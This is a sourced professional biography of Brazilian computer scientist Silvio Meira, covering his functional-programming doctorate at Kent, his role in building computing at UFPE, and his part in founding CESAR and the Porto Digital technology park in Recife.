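# Silvio Meira: a professional biography

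## Education: from Taperoá to a doctorate at Kent, 1955–1985

Silvio Romero de Lemos Meira (born 1955 in Taperoá, in the northeastern Brazilian state of Paraíba) is a computer scientist who has spent most of his career in Recife, the capital of neighbouring Pernambuco. He is professor emeritus at the Federal University of Pernambuco (UFPE), the public university where he took his master's degree and later taught. Its computing school, the Centro de Informática (CIn), began as a department in 1983 and became a centre in 1999, according to the timeline in *Memória CIn/UFPE* (Almeida, 2021), the university press's history of the school. Meira and colleagues founded CESAR, a private non-profit innovation institute, in 1996. He also helped create Porto Digital, a technology park in Recife's historic centre that dates from 2000.

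The main source for Meira's early years is his own account, chiefly in an interview that de Pierro (2021) published as *Um realista esperançoso*. His father was an inspector for Sanbra, a Brazilian arm of the multinational Bunge, and the family moved around the Northeast every three years for his job. His mother, a schoolteacher, taught him to read before he was four. Meira arrived in Recife in time for the second year of secondary school.

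### Engineering at ITA, computing at UFPE

Friends influenced Meira to take the entrance exam for the Instituto Tecnológico de Aeronáutica (ITA), an engineering school in São José dos Campos, São Paulo state, where he had not planned to study. He went south intending to return. He entered ITA in 1973 and graduated in electronic engineering in 1977.

Soon after arriving, Meira says, he found out that computers existed, and he learned to program on the school's IBM 1130. The machine had 16 kilobytes of memory, enough for about eight typed pages, and he remembers the "algorithmic gymnastics" needed to get anything done in so little space. UFPE had owned the same model since 1967. According to Almeida, that machine had 64 kilobytes of memory, filled a large room with its peripherals and ran one program at a time. At ITA people mostly programmed to solve engineering problems, but Meira was fascinated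 by how to recast a mathematical problem so that a machine could work through it. He says programming turned him away from a career as an engineer.

Back in Recife, Meira began UFPE's master's in informatics and sat the public examination for a junior lectureship. Paulo Cunha, a computer scientist who later worked beside him every day, remembers him as a lecturer in Electronics. The master's programme had taken its first class in 1974, and Cunha defended its first dissertation in 1977. Computing shared a department with statistics. Múcio Gomes, who had helped to set up the courses, told Almeida that in the early days he taught practically every subject because there was nobody else to do it. In 1978, while in the department, Meira came to see programming as a scientific field in itself.

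Clylton Galamba, whom de Pierro names as Clylton Fernandes, supervised Meira's dissertation, on the simulation of network protocols. A protocol is the set of rules by which computers exchange messages, including when each may send, how the receiver confirms that a message has arrived, and what happens if one is lost. Simulating a protocol in software lets a researcher study how it behaves without owning a network. Few people in Recife knew the subject. Almeida writes that UFPE had no networks specialist when it joined other universities in founding a national laboratory for computer networks in 1979, and that the University of São Paulo offered a master's place to train one. Meira's dissertation was already under way by then, but probably nobody counted a student's unfinished work as expertise.

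Meira's dissertation was unfinished partly because of another job. In the late 1970s a group of Brazilian universities, including UFPE, bought equipment from the American manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), and Galamba asked Meira to look after the university's computer systems. Meira had to set up the new mainframe to serve the whole campus and every course, and to handle office work such as payroll and student enrolment. He calls the work a great education, though it delayed his dissertation by two years.

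De Pierro, in a question to Meira, calls the DEC machine UFPE's first large computer, and Meira agrees. Almeida's history lists two earlier computers at the university. An IBM 1130 arrived in 1967, followed by a Burroughs B-500, which took over the payroll and the entrance examination from the overloaded IBM. The DEC machine was the first large one only if neither of these counts as large.

### Kent and functional programming

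Meira completed his master's in 1981 and left the same year for the University of Kent at Canterbury on a scholarship from CNPq, Brazil's national research council. He says he chose England because he wanted somewhere different. His supervisor there was David Turner, a British computer scientist and a leading figure in functional programming.

In most programming languages, a program is a sequence of instructions. One instruction may set x to 5 and a later one may change it to 6, so the value of x depends on which instructions have already run. A functional program is instead a set of function definitions, much like those in algebra, and x keeps its value once it has one. For example, a programmer can define the sign of x with three equations, which make it 1 if x is above zero, −1 if x is below zero, and 0 if x equals zero. Because values don't change, a reader can replace any expression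 with its value without altering the program's meaning, and can reason about the program as if it were a set of equations. Researchers of the period often called such languages "applicative" because running a program consists of applying functions to arguments.

Turner had been designing these languages for almost a decade when Meira arrived. He taught at the University of St Andrews from 1972 to 1976, according to his Kent staff page, *David Turner*, and spent most of his later career at Kent. During a course at St Andrews in the autumn of 1972, he invented a small notation that became SASL, the St Andrews Static Language, as Turner (2019) recalls in *Some History of Functional Programming Languages*. KRC, a miniature version for teaching, followed in 1979–80. He developed a third language, Miranda, between 1983 and 1986, and Meira's doctorate overlapped with most of that work. In 1983 Meira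 wrote an unpublished description of KRC's syntax and semantics.

In its notice for the *Peter Landin Semantics Seminar*, the British Computer Society credits the three languages with a strong influence on the field and on the emergence of Haskell, now one of the best-known functional languages. Speaker biographies tend to be generous, but Turner lists 27 sites that had SASL around 1986, three of them commercial, and notes that nearly everything in Miranda reappears in Haskell.

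SASL from 1976, and Miranda after it, were "lazy", meaning that the machine evaluates an argument only when it needs the value. If a function takes two arguments and returns the first, but calculating the second would go on for ever, a machine that evaluates both beforehand never finishes, while a lazy one returns the first at once. The drawback is repeated work. If `double x = x + x` is applied to 3 × 4, substituting the argument as it stands gives (3 × 4) + (3 × 4), and the machine multiplies twice. Christopher Wadsworth showed in a 1971 Oxford thesis how to avoid this by treating the program as a graph. Both halves of the sum point to a single node holding 3 × 4, so the machine multiplies only once.

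Turner's best-known contribution was a way of building such a machine. Turner (1979), in *A New Implementation Technique for Applicative Languages*, took results from combinatory logic and used them to translate a program into a form with no bound variables, that is, with no names such as the x in `double x`. What remains is a string of fixed operators called combinators. Three are enough to show the idea:

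- `S f g x` becomes `f x (g x)`
- `K c x` becomes `c`
- `I x` becomes `x`

If addition is written as `plus`, then `double x` is `plus x x`. Mechanical translation turns this definition into `S (S (K plus) I) I`, which no longer contains x. Applying the result to 7 gives `plus 7 7` after five applications of the rules. The machine only rewrites the graph, so it needs no table of names and current values. Turner compared his machine with a conventional interpreter and found several advantages. The most important was that it ran programs much faster when they made heavy use of functions that operate on other functions.

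However, the translation can produce needlessly long code. Under a standard rule of the underlying logic, `plus` can replace a function that merely passes x on to it. This shortens the code for `double` to `S plus I`, which reaches `plus 7 7` in two steps instead of five. Removing steps matters when the machine repeats them millions of times, and Meira's first paper from Kent, in 1984, was about better combinator code.

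### The thesis and the cost of never overwriting

Good combinator code removes only part of the overhead. The ban on changing stored values adds more, which no compiler can remove completely.

A list of 1,000 items can be stored as a chain of cells, each holding one item and the address of the next cell. To change the last item, a program in a conventional language follows the chain to the end and overwrites that item, which takes one write. A functional program can't change existing cells, so it makes a new last cell. Cell 999 still holds the address of the old one and can't be changed either, so the program copies it with the new address. It then copies cell 998, and so on back to the front, creating 1,000 new cells in total. Wikipedia's *Persistent data structure* gives the same worst case in general terms, with time proportional to the length of the list.

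In return, the old list stays intact, and any part of the program that still refers to it can keep using it. *Immutability and Persistence*, a set of University of Chicago teaching notes, adds that compilers try hard to find parts that old and new versions can share, though some extra memory use is unavoidable. How much they can share depends on where the change is made. Changing the first item of the list takes one new cell, which points to the 999 old ones.

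It depends even more on the algorithm. Suppose a program has to change all 1,000 items in a list. If it changes them one at a time, rebuilding the list up to the changed item each time, it creates 1 + 2 + … + 1,000 = 500,500 cells. If it builds the new list in a single pass, it creates 1,000. Both programs are purely functional and give the same answer, but the first does about 500 times as much copying. A different data structure also helps. Changing one item in a balanced tree of 1,000 means copying only the nodes on the path to it, about ten in all. So a programmer who moves an algorithm from a conventional language to a functional one has to ask whether it can be reformulated without losing efficiency. Researchers in the 1980s did not know whether this was always possible.

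This was the subject of Meira's doctoral thesis, *On the efficiency of applicative algorithms* (1985). Its title refers to algorithms, whereas much of the work around him dealt with the efficiency of language implementations. His papers from the period cover both. The 1984 paper concerns implementation, where a program runs faster because the compiler produces better code, without the programmer changing anything. One of its sources is Mycroft's 1981 Edinburgh thesis, *Abstract interpretation and optimising transformations for applicative programs*, which describes ways of transforming functional programs so that they run better on ordinary sequential computers. Mycroft justified these transformations by abstract interpretation, which means analysing a program with approximate values in place of real ones. For example, a negative number times a positive one is negative, whatever the two numbers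 are. A compiler can use the same kind of reasoning to work out that a function will certainly need its argument. It can then safely calculate the argument straight away and skip the bookkeeping that lazy evaluation requires. By 1983 Meira was preparing a paper on applying such methods to combinator code.

Meira's clearest algorithmic result appeared in a three-page article in *Information Processing Letters*. *A linear applicative solution for the set union problem* (Meira, 1985) presents a functional solution in which the work grows in direct proportion to the size of the input. In the usual sense of the term, which *Topics in Data Structures* (1999) follows, the set union problem is to maintain a collection of sets with no members in common while a program merges some of them and looks up which set an item belongs to. The textbook method makes each item point towards a representative of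 its set and merges two sets by redirecting a pointer. The problem is a hard test case for a functional language because such languages forbid this kind of in-place change.

Meira may have had a simpler task in mind, such as combining two lists into one without duplicates. In his short reference list he cites only Haskell Curry (a founder of combinatory logic), Turner, Simon Peyton Jones (a functional programming researcher) and himself, and nobody from the literature on set union algorithms. Either way, the article is about designing the algorithm to suit the language, which is also the subject of the thesis.

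Meira continued working on the topic for a while after his doctorate. He presented *Deriving Applicative Programs from Formal Specifications* (1987) at SBES, the Brazilian symposium on software engineering. The paper is about turning a precise statement of what a program should do into a functional program that does it. By then he was working in Recife, and software engineering was becoming his main field.

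### Return to Recife

Meira kept his ties to UFPE during his doctorate. Cunha, who returned from his doctorate in Canada in 1981 just as Meira was leaving, told Almeida that Meira stayed in touch with his colleagues in Recife, and the set union article lists both Kent and UFPE as its author's addresses. So when Meira told de Pierro that he joined UFPE as a lecturer in 1985, he was probably referring to his move into computing. Cunha recalls that Meira, on his return, found Electronics at a standstill and moved to the Department of Informatics, which had separated from statistics in 1983. That same year the two of them and Galamba drew up a long-term plan for computing at the university.

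Few people in Brazil had a doctorate in computing when Meira returned. He says a letter from CNPq was waiting to welcome him home and told him he was the 49th. The figure comes from his memory of the letter.

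## Building computer science at the Federal University of Pernambuco, 1985–2014

Meira told de Pierro that UFPE had four people with doctorates in computing in 1985. Fernando Fonseca, a lecturer in the department, remembers three from the years before (Cunha, Sérgio Sette and Sonia Sette), so Meira was probably the fourth. If CNPq's letter was also right, about one in twelve of the people in Brazil with doctorates in computing worked at UFPE.

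### The 1985 plan

Meira, Galamba and Cunha, who all already had offers from large companies, wanted to make Recife known for computing within 15 years. Their plan set a target of 20 doctorate holders by 2000. Meira typed it on his father's Olivetti typewriter and says he took it on as a mission in life.

Some of the groundwork predated the plan. The 1983 split from statistics had left the department with just over 30 lecturers, many of them part-timers with jobs in industry. Cunha, who ran the postgraduate programme, had cut its teaching staff from about 20 to eight, all full-time. Lecturers had also begun to leave for doctorates abroad. Fonseca told Almeida that Marina Roesler was the first to go and that her example encouraged the others. The plan set a numerical target and a deadline, and gave everyone else a reason to follow her.

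The three men divided the work according to temperament. According to Galamba, Meira handled machines and obtained equipment, while Galamba looked after buildings and wiring and kept the peace. Cunha dealt with institutions. Galamba calls himself and Meira "erratic" and says Cunha gave them the balance they lacked.

### A curriculum ahead of its teachers

Meira had used e-mail at Kent, but in Recife he found punched cards, and he says it was like going back to the Middle Ages. The most important change of the next few years, however, was to the department's curriculum.

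The old degree took four years and contained only a little mathematics, algebra and logic. Teresa Ludermir, who graduated in the third class, remembers that students would finish the first year, take a course at IBM's Recife office and easily get a good job at a bank. In the 1980s, according to Almeida, fewer than 30% of entrants completed the degree. Carlos Ferraz, a student in the mid-1980s, recalls almost 40 graduates from a class of 50, so the completion rate either varied a lot or was already improving.

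The new degree took five years and was more like engineering, with a lot of physics and calculus. It added networks, operating systems, real-time systems, object-oriented programming, new kinds of database, and functional languages, Meira's subject at Kent. Undergraduates and postgraduates studied much the same material. There were also courses in economics and management, because many graduates would later run the data-processing centres of large companies. To keep students from leaving early, the department started paying them to work on university projects.

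Meira says he created this curriculum, but Galamba says the two shared an office and worked it out together, course by course, with syllabuses and reading lists. Galamba's account is more specific and fits how they had worked since their days in the computer centre.

Meira has described the curriculum as "almost impossible" for the existing staff to teach. Most of them had a master's degree or were still studying for one. They could leave the department or go away to take a doctorate, and many chose the doctorate. UFPE introduced the courses before its teachers had finished training, so for some years students must have had teachers who were only a little ahead of them. Meira says everybody was learning because they were the first generation.

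### Doctorates abroad

Cunha told Almeida that seven to nine people a year left for foreign doctorates between 1982 and 1992, and that at one point 45 were away. They included both lecturers and new master's graduates. Most went to Europe, especially Britain. Hermano Perrelli, who left for Glasgow in September 1989 with his wife and two children, remembers Meira and Cunha constantly telling people they had to go. Students wrote to possible supervisors using a dial-up modem in Meira's office, which was linked to a research network in São Paulo.

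CNPq paid for many of these places. Cunha, its coordinator for computing, recalls a meeting to allocate 12 doctoral scholarships for the whole of Brazil, at which UFPE received seven. He presents this as a success, and it was one for Recife, but it also suggests that the plan benefited from its leaders being present when the money was divided. Meira also sat on CNPq's computing committee, which often took him to Brasília.

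The risk was that people who went abroad would not come back. Ludermir had a work visa in London and was a year away from a British passport when Galamba telephoned to say that a post was coming up and the forms were in the mail. When the three leaders travelled in Europe, they stayed with their students, and Ludermir suspects they did so partly to check that everyone still meant to return. When Edna Barros came home from Germany in 1993, there was no permanent vacancy, so the department hired her as a visiting professor.

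Seven to nine departures a year for ten years makes 70 to 90 people, but the teaching staff grew only from about 30 to about 40 between 1985 and 2000. Even allowing for retirements, a large share of these doctors must have made their careers elsewhere. Cunha mentions former students who became professors at the University of São Paulo and at Unicamp, the state university at Campinas.

Permanent posts were scarce. When the education ministry offered UFPE new lectureships during Fernando Henrique Cardoso's presidency, which began in 1995, Meira went to Brasília to argue that computing needed 15. The ministry gave the department eight and the rest of the university nine. The department then argued successfully for one of those nine, which Meira says infuriated the colleagues who lost out.

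### Buildings, computers and a doctoral programme

In 1985 Marco Maciel, a senator from Pernambuco, became minister of education. Galamba says he and his colleagues used to meet Maciel at Recife airport to pitch their projects. The rector obtained ministry money for a new building on condition that the department become a centre of excellence. The department chose computer networks and distributed systems as its specialty because it already had a recognised research group in the field. The funds were available by March 1986, and the following year the department began planning a 1,200-square-metre block with laboratories, two classrooms and 14 offices.

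Galamba and Meira, both engineers, did much of the technical design themselves. Galamba handled the structure and the electrical system, while Meira handled communications, the laboratories and the choice of computers. They ran the cables along the outside of the walls so that a laboratory could be moved without breaking plaster. Meira says they used to reach the site at 6:30 a.m., before their eight o'clock classes.

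They also learned to spend their budget before the deadline. Any money the department had not committed by 31 December went back to the ministry. In 1985 Meira fought for leftover funds and got very little, because he had no purchases ready. The next year the department collected price quotations for everything it might want. Meira then stayed at the university on New Year's Eve until the ministry's system closed, and did the same for the next two or three years.

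Every Brazilian university had trouble buying good computers because the country reserved much of the market for domestic manufacturers. From 1988 to 1993 Meira led ProTeM-CC, a CNPq programme that linked computing research at several universities and paid for machines, scholarships, travel and exchanges. It probably did more for computing outside Pernambuco than any of his other work in this period.

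Capes, the federal agency that grades postgraduate courses, raised the master's programme from C to B and then, in 1988, to A. Galamba gives Cunha most of the credit because Cunha was the one with the patience for evaluations.

In 1991 Meira was in charge of postgraduate studies, and the proposal for a doctoral programme was moving slowly through the university. He found a gap in the rules that let him send it straight to the ministry and Capes, where he knew people from his committee work. Capes approved the doctorate, although UFPE had never formally submitted it. The rector called Meira in to explain, and the university then completed the paperwork retroactively. The first students began in 1992. This account is Meira's own, but the dates agree with Almeida's timeline.

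### Did the plan reach its target?

It very probably did. Almeida says the plan aimed for a fivefold increase in the number of people with doctorates teaching undergraduates, which would have raised it from four to the same 20. By 2000, 20 would have been only half of a staff of about 40, after nearly two decades of sending people abroad and hiring those who returned. Almeida describes the change as fast and successful, though she is writing the university's own history and relies heavily on the people who made the change.

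The news magazine *Veja* named the department a centre of excellence in 1997. De Pierro reports that by January 2021 CIn had close to 100 professors with doctorates and had awarded more than 2,100 master's degrees and 500 doctorates.

A weakness of the plan was that it changed the supply of graduates without regard to what local employers wanted, and many of the best left Recife after graduating.

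### From department to centre

A 1968 federal law required universities like UFPE to have centres under the rectory and departments within the centres. Computing was one department within the centre for exact and natural sciences. As a separate centre, it could deal directly with the rectory and compete for resources on equal terms with physics or engineering.

Ferraz says that Meira led the proposal and wrote the first version, and that the other professors contributed to it. It described a centre without the usual rigid hierarchy. Officials in the rector's office advised that the University Council would not pass it because it conflicted with the university's statute, so the department rewrote it.

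Cunha, by then pro-rector for research and postgraduate studies, had to persuade the council. Over about a year, the rector, Mozart Neves Ramos, took him to all nine existing centres. Cunha usually spoke for two hours at each, explaining that computing was useful to every discipline and that he wasn't asking for extra posts. He then presented the case to the council twice. As the vote approached at the second meeting, members began to object that a tenth centre would reduce everyone else's share of scarce money. The affair of the nine lectureships had given them some reason to worry about this.

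Edmilson Santos de Lima, a geologist, rescued the proposal by suggesting that the council approve the centre for three years and then review it. The council agreed, but the review never took place. CIn was created in 1999 as the first new centre since the university's founding, with Ana Carolina Salgado as its first elected director.

Part of Meira's design seems to have survived the rewriting. Perrelli says that CIn organised itself by function, around its undergraduate and postgraduate teaching services, because departments tend to turn into "little boxes with owners". The undergraduate curriculum of the 1980s lasted about as long as the plan it served. In 2000 the new centre reformed the degree, making it more flexible and adding options.

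### Research and supervision

Meira's research moved in these years from functional programming to software engineering, the study of how to specify, build, test and maintain software systems. The 1987 paper on deriving programs from formal specifications belongs to both fields. Julio Glasner, a technician at CIn, remembers that Meira and a student also designed a multitasking environment called Aqua, which Glasner compares to Windows and considers well ahead of its time.

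The fullest summary of Meira's academic career is in *A Construção do Futuro Digital em uma Trajetória de Inovação e Impacto*, a tribute by four computer scientists, including Garcia and Eduardo Almeida (not the Almeida who is the historian of CIn). They write that Meira helped to build the largest software engineering group in Brazil. Three of the four work at CIn, so they are partly praising their own group.

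He moved beyond the specialism. In the mid-1990s his former assistant, Ismar Kaufman, taught the information systems course and rebuilt it with Meira's guidance. Students now learned how organisations plan, secure and manage their systems, from articles that business schools abroad were more likely to teach than computing departments were. Meira, who admitted that he was "scattered" deep down, told de Pierro that the pleasure of being a professor lay in learning, and that he liked to take a problem he couldn't solve and work it out by teaching it. This drew him towards problems outside his field and eventually outside the university.

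A late example is a 2021 article that Meira wrote with Kellyton Brito and Paulo Adeodato, listed in the dblp computer science bibliography. It examines how candidates' performance on social media correlates with their results in Brazilian presidential elections, a subject far from combinator code. Such a correlation can't by itself show whether social media wins votes or whether popular candidates attract more attention online.

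Biographies of Meira disagree about the basic numbers of his academic career:

| | Figures given | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Joined UFPE | 1978 or 1985 | Temporary post first, permanent return to computing later |
| Scientific papers | 54 or more than 300 | Journal articles only, or conference papers as well |
| Theses supervised | 147, more than 150 or more than 170 | Different dates and ways of counting |

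According to Almeida, Meira started teaching on the computing degree in 1978 as a *professor colaborador*, roughly a substitute lecturer, while he was still a master's student. He took a different job in the new department when he came back from Kent in 1985. Garcia and colleagues say that he joined CIn in 1978, but CIn did not exist until 1999.

The counts of 54 and 300 papers differ too much for one to be simply out of date. The lower figure, for "scientific articles", comes from the fact box in de Pierro's interview. The higher one appears in the tribute and in Meira's profile at the Berkman Klein Center, a Harvard internet research institute where he was once a fellow. The lower figure probably includes only journal articles, which would leave out most of his papers, because computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences.

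A safe estimate is that Meira supervised about 150 doctoral theses and master's dissertations. Garcia and colleagues give the most precise count, 27 doctoral theses and 120 master's dissertations, for a total of 147, but they also write "more than 150" in the same text. The Berkman Klein Center also gives more than 150, counted from 1985. The speaker biography that CIn-UFPE published for a conference in April 2026 puts the total at more than 170. Joint supervision and work finished after his retirement may each explain part of the difference. If nearly all of these students were at CIn, Meira supervised about one in 18 of all the master's and doctoral students it had produced by 2021.

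### National posts

Meira was a founding member of the Brazilian Computer Society (SBC), created in 1978 when he was 23, and later its president. The Berkman Klein Center also lists him as a board member of CNPq, where he represented computer science, and of Finep, the federal innovation agency. The center names him as a founding member of the national committee for quality in higher education and of the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee, which the government set up in 1995 to coordinate the internet in Brazil.

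The profile gives no dates for these posts. The CNPq work is the easiest to connect to results, because Meira says it helped him get the doctoral programme approved in 1991. When the profile appeared, after his retirement, he was also chairing INES, the National Institute of Science and Technology for Software Engineering, based in Recife.

### Retirement and emeritus status

Meira retired from UFPE in 2014 as full professor of software engineering. The university later made him professor emeritus. De Pierro used the title in January 2021, so Meira had received it by then.

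The title is honorary. Under UFPE's *Resolução Nº 03/2010* (2010), it is open only to retired professors who have distinguished themselves in teaching, research, outreach and university administration. The professor's centre must propose the name, with at least two-thirds of its council in favour. The University Council then votes in secret, and two-thirds of all its serving members must agree, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against. UFPE can award no more than six such titles a year.

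## Founding CESAR and Porto Digital, 1993 to the present

By 1993 the department's professors had noticed how many of their graduates were leaving Recife. Meira told Almeida that he and his colleagues had not warned local companies to expect a different kind of graduate, so students who finished the new degree found the same vacancies as before. Geber Ramalho, a CIn professor and former chair of CESAR's board, says local business owners did not understand complex programming work, so the people who could do it left the city.

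Estimates of how many left vary. Meira told de Pierro that about 60% of UFPE's computing graduates left Pernambuco. Almeida writes that about half left Brazil in the early 1990s, and Meira put the share above 80% for some years. If 60% left the state and half left the country, five out of six of those who moved went abroad, which seems too many. Ashoka's *Silvio Meira* (2011), a profile by an organisation that supports social entrepreneurs, describes banks in Rio de Janeiro and São Paulo hiring his students away. André Santos, CIn's director in 2021, remembers employers both in other states and abroad. Almeida probably wrote "country" loosely to mean "state". Nobody cites a count of graduates to support these percentages.

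### An institute to attract harder problems

The professors decided to change the work available in Recife. Meira describes CESAR (the Centro de Estudos e Sistemas Avançados do Recife) as an "attractor of complex problems". Companies elsewhere would send Recife the kind of work that graduates were leaving to find, so graduates could do it without moving. Meira told Assad in *Silvio Meira* (2011) that the founders knew they would never keep every graduate, but they also hoped to attract people who had graduated in other places.

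Almeida names four founders: Meira, Cunha, Ismar Kaufman and Fábio Silva, who had recently arrived from Unicamp. Until then, companies hired professors as private consultants, and the department's own projects were purely academic. The founders studied institutions abroad and compared Brazilian ones from Campina Grande to Rio Grande do Sul.

CESAR's founders found that conflicts had followed where professors had set up for-profit companies tied to their universities. Almeida does not list the conflicts, but they probably arose because a professor who owns shares in a company has a private interest in how the university uses its laboratories, its students and the professor's own time. The founders therefore made CESAR a non-profit association with no shareholders, so any surplus goes back into its work.

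CESAR's first funding was public. It began as a project at Facepe, Pernambuco's research foundation. Meira wrote a long document for the project, arguing that the department should turn master's dissertations into products instead of leaving them unused. Kaufman now finds the document almost innocent because it contained nothing about entrepreneurship, and he credits Silva with adding it. Banco do Nordeste, a federal development bank, paid for the initial infrastructure, and Almeida says the project became fully viable through CNPq's ProTeM-CC programme, which Meira had led until 1993.

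After that, CESAR had to get its income from companies. A company brings it a problem and pays for a project, and CESAR hires people to solve it. Meira told Assad in 2011 that CESAR had grown in under five years from fewer than 10 clients to more than 50, with about 100 projects for customers in Brazil, South Korea, China, Europe and the United States. About 500 people worked there, and about 200 more worked at Pitang, a software company CESAR owned.

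Taxpayers indirectly fund some of the research that companies commission from institutes like CESAR. Brazil's Informatics Law of 1991 gives makers of computing and telecommunications equipment tax relief if they invest part of their revenue in research and development, which they can do themselves or pay an outside institute to do.

Once CESAR had learned how to do something and started to repeat it, it turned that work into a separate company so the institute was free to work on new problems. Almeida says CESAR produced about 30 firms between 1996 and 2006. One was Meantime, which grew out of a project that Ramalho coordinated in 1999 and became the first Brazilian company to make games for mobile phones. Almeida says many companies from that period are still active, but she does not list the 30 or give a survival rate.

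Ashoka credits Meira with creating CESAR's education unit, then called Cesar.edu, which had trained 230 students by 2011. It is now CESAR School and offers undergraduate and postgraduate courses in computer science, software engineering and design. Meira told de Pierro that CESAR's professional master's, which dates from 2006, was the first in computing in Brazil. According to Almeida's timeline, CIn started one the same year, so CESAR was ahead by a few months at most.

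Meira wrote CESAR's founding document and knew the funding agencies, but Silva supplied much of the strategy, and all four founders worked to set it up. Ashoka gives Meira too much credit when it writes that he created CESAR and names no co-founder. Meira was CESAR's chief scientist in 2011 and probably gave up the post around 2014, when he retired from UFPE.

### Porto Digital and the old centre

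CESAR was too small to solve the problem alone. Meira says that after nearly five years its founders concluded that Recife needed a local innovation system, with investors, new businesses and outside companies in one territory. He and Cunha proposed a technology park together with Cláudio Marinho, the state secretary for science, technology and the environment under Governor Jarbas Vasconcelos. Its first name was Pernambuco Digital, and Antônio Lavareda, who advised the government on political marketing, suggested Porto Digital.

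The park's most unusual feature is its location in the historic centre, which Meira opposed at first. He wanted to build beside the university, and he and his colleagues planned two 20-storey towers with 40,000 square metres of space. He saw the old centre as an enormous problem because it was a protected historic area. Its port had been declining since the 1970s and was finished by the mid-1990s. Marinho, an urban planner, argued that a software industry could bring people and money back. Meira gave in at a meeting in one of the district's squares at the end of 1999 and promised to work for the idea with all his strength.

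He gave this account to Assad in 2011. Ten years later he told de Pierro that a shortage of resources had made it impossible to do everything at UFPE. Both reasons may have mattered, but Ramalho also remembers Marinho moving the project to the centre, so Marinho probably chose the site.

Much of Porto Digital's initial funding came from the state's sale of its electricity company, Celpe. The state also lent the park a building for ten years, and the rent pays for managers, training and marketing. When the park wins project money from federal bodies such as Finep, the state also contributes.

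The new park also needed companies. CESAR agreed to move all its staff there, which gave the park an anchor tenant while others decided whether to join. Meira remembers three or four companies at the start. Restaurants, bars and cafés followed, although nobody had planned for them.

The state and the city gave the park a legal basis, and a private non-profit body, the Núcleo de Gestão do Porto Digital, runs it on their behalf. Its board sets policy and appoints the executives, while an executive president manages the park. Portuguese uses *presidente* for both the board's chair and the executive president, so the two jobs are easily confused. Silva was the first executive president, from 2000 to 2003. By 2011 Meira had chaired the board for ten years, and he was still a board member in January 2021. Pierre Lucena was executive president in 2026.

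### The tax cut

Recife cut the ISS, its municipal tax on services, from 5% to 2% of billings for technology companies in the park. In return, the companies commit to increasing their revenue by improving their staff's qualifications and becoming more competitive.

At the lower rate, a company has to bill two and a half times as much for the city to collect the same amount of tax. Meira told Assad that the software industry as a whole had exceeded that increase, and that Recife was collecting much more from it than in 2000. Marinho told Almeida that each worker in the park brings in six times the city's average in tax, even at the reduced rate.

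Neither argument shows how much of the growth the tax cut caused. Software might have grown in Recife anyway, and a company that moved to the park from elsewhere in the city just started paying less tax. Meira also says that a fair number of local technology companies stayed outside the park and paid the full rate because they didn't think moving was worthwhile.

Nobody appears to have published an independent estimate of the tax incentive's cost. A rough upper limit for 2020 is 3% of the park's reported revenue of R$2.86 billion, or about R$86 million. The cost was probably lower, because some of that revenue may not have been taxable in Recife and some companies would not have come at a 5% tax rate. *Porto Digital Built a Tech Hub on a Tax Break* (Williams, 2026) reports that Brazil's tax reform is phasing out the 2% rate.

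### How the park counts its growth

Meira gave Assad the park's figures for 2008 and 2010, and later ones come from its annual results:

| Year | Companies | Workers | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 140 | 4,000 | R$450 million |
| 2010 | 170 | 6,000 | R$700 million |
| 2019 | not given | 11,659 | R$2.35 billion |
| 2020 | 349 | 13,378 | R$2.86 billion |
| 2024 | 475 | 21,551 | R$6.2 billion |
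| 2025 | 541 | 24,079 | not given |

The revenue figures are not adjusted for inflation. Meira told de Pierro that revenue in 2019 was R$2.5 billion, up 24% from 2018. The park's own survey shows the same growth rate but a lower total, so R$2.5 billion is probably a generous rounding.

Porto Digital disclosed that only 119 of its 349 companies answered the survey for 2020. For the rest, it reused the previous year's figures if the company had answered then, and otherwise assumed no revenue and three workers. The assumed workers hardly affect the total, because even three for each of the 230 missing companies would make up only 690 of the 13,378.

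The revenue figure is harder to interpret. The park counts companies that have never answered as zero, which makes the total too low and can make growth look too high. If a company with R$50 million in revenue answers for the first time, the total rises by R$50 million even if the company hasn't grown. If it then stops answering, the total doesn't fall, because the park repeats its last figure. The park has clearly grown a great deal, but the exact rate from one year to the next is not very reliable.

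The park's latest employment figure is 24,079. Júlio (2026), in *Pernambuco liderou empregos em Tecnologia da Informação no Nordeste em 2025*, puts formal jobs in information and communication technology at about 22,000 for the whole state, roughly 2,000 fewer. Both figures can be right, but the park's total is not a count of local programmers, since it includes estimates and may also include accountants, contractors, business owners and people who work remotely from other states.

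The park has grown more slowly than Meira hoped. According to Ashoka, his goal in 2011 was 200 companies and 20,000 employees, apparently by 2015. The park easily passed the first number but did not reach the second until after 2020. Meira told Assad that parks take about 25 years to mature, and that people should judge this one around 2025, once the first leaders had moved on and the state mattered less. New people now run the park, but how much it still depends on government will be clearer when the tax break ends.

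### Objections inside the university

Meira says other professors told him it was wrong to train people for the market. He replies that CIn has places for 270 new undergraduates a year, and they can't all become professors or researchers. Most of them want to work on practical problems in companies.

A more serious worry is that company money may shape what a university studies. Ramalho told Almeida that UFPE provides only about 5% of CIn's budget, presumably leaving out salaries, and that the rest comes from projects CIn brings in. Its partnership with Motorola began in 2002 and comes up for renewal every year. This gives CIn a strong reason to keep its clients happy. Augusto Sampaio says professors who take part do more relevant research and teach better because they can use real examples, though he coordinates the Motorola work himself. The projects also bring a concrete benefit by paying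 for scholarships that the public agencies can't cover.

Meira went further than most of his colleagues, telling Assad that innovation happens in the market and not in the university. This seems too strong given CIn's record. Since 2000 it has run an entrepreneurship course, nicknamed *Projetão*, in which students from different subjects must produce an innovative project. In Loco, a location technology company, started there.

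### Who gained from the new district

Urban researchers have raised other objections. In *The city marketing strategies of Porto Digital*, Simas, Oliveira and Carvalho (2020) draw on documents, interviews and observation to argue that the park uses the language of innovation to market the district, and that the result is gentrification. They say property has become more expensive, some of the poorer residents have left, and companies have taken up much of the space. Fernandes and Lacerda (2023), in *Entre inovação e valorização imobiliária*, call the park's history controversial and place it between innovation and rising property values. However, a later article by Marques and Lacerda, *Mercado de tecnologia como vetor da revitalização de áreas históricas* (2024), treats the initiative as a success.

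The clearest example of the inequality is Pilar, a poor community in the same district. *O assistencialismo caracterizado como desenvolvimento urbano* (Rocha Júnior et al., 2024) reports that Pilar has about 1,315 residents and a Human Development Index of 0.700, among the worst in Recife. The index combines income, education and life expectancy on a scale from 0 to 1. In 2002 the city drew up a programme to improve the area. Meira acknowledged the problem in 2011, when he told Assad that the community with the lowest index in Recife was in the centre, opposite the city hall, and that the city was investing there.

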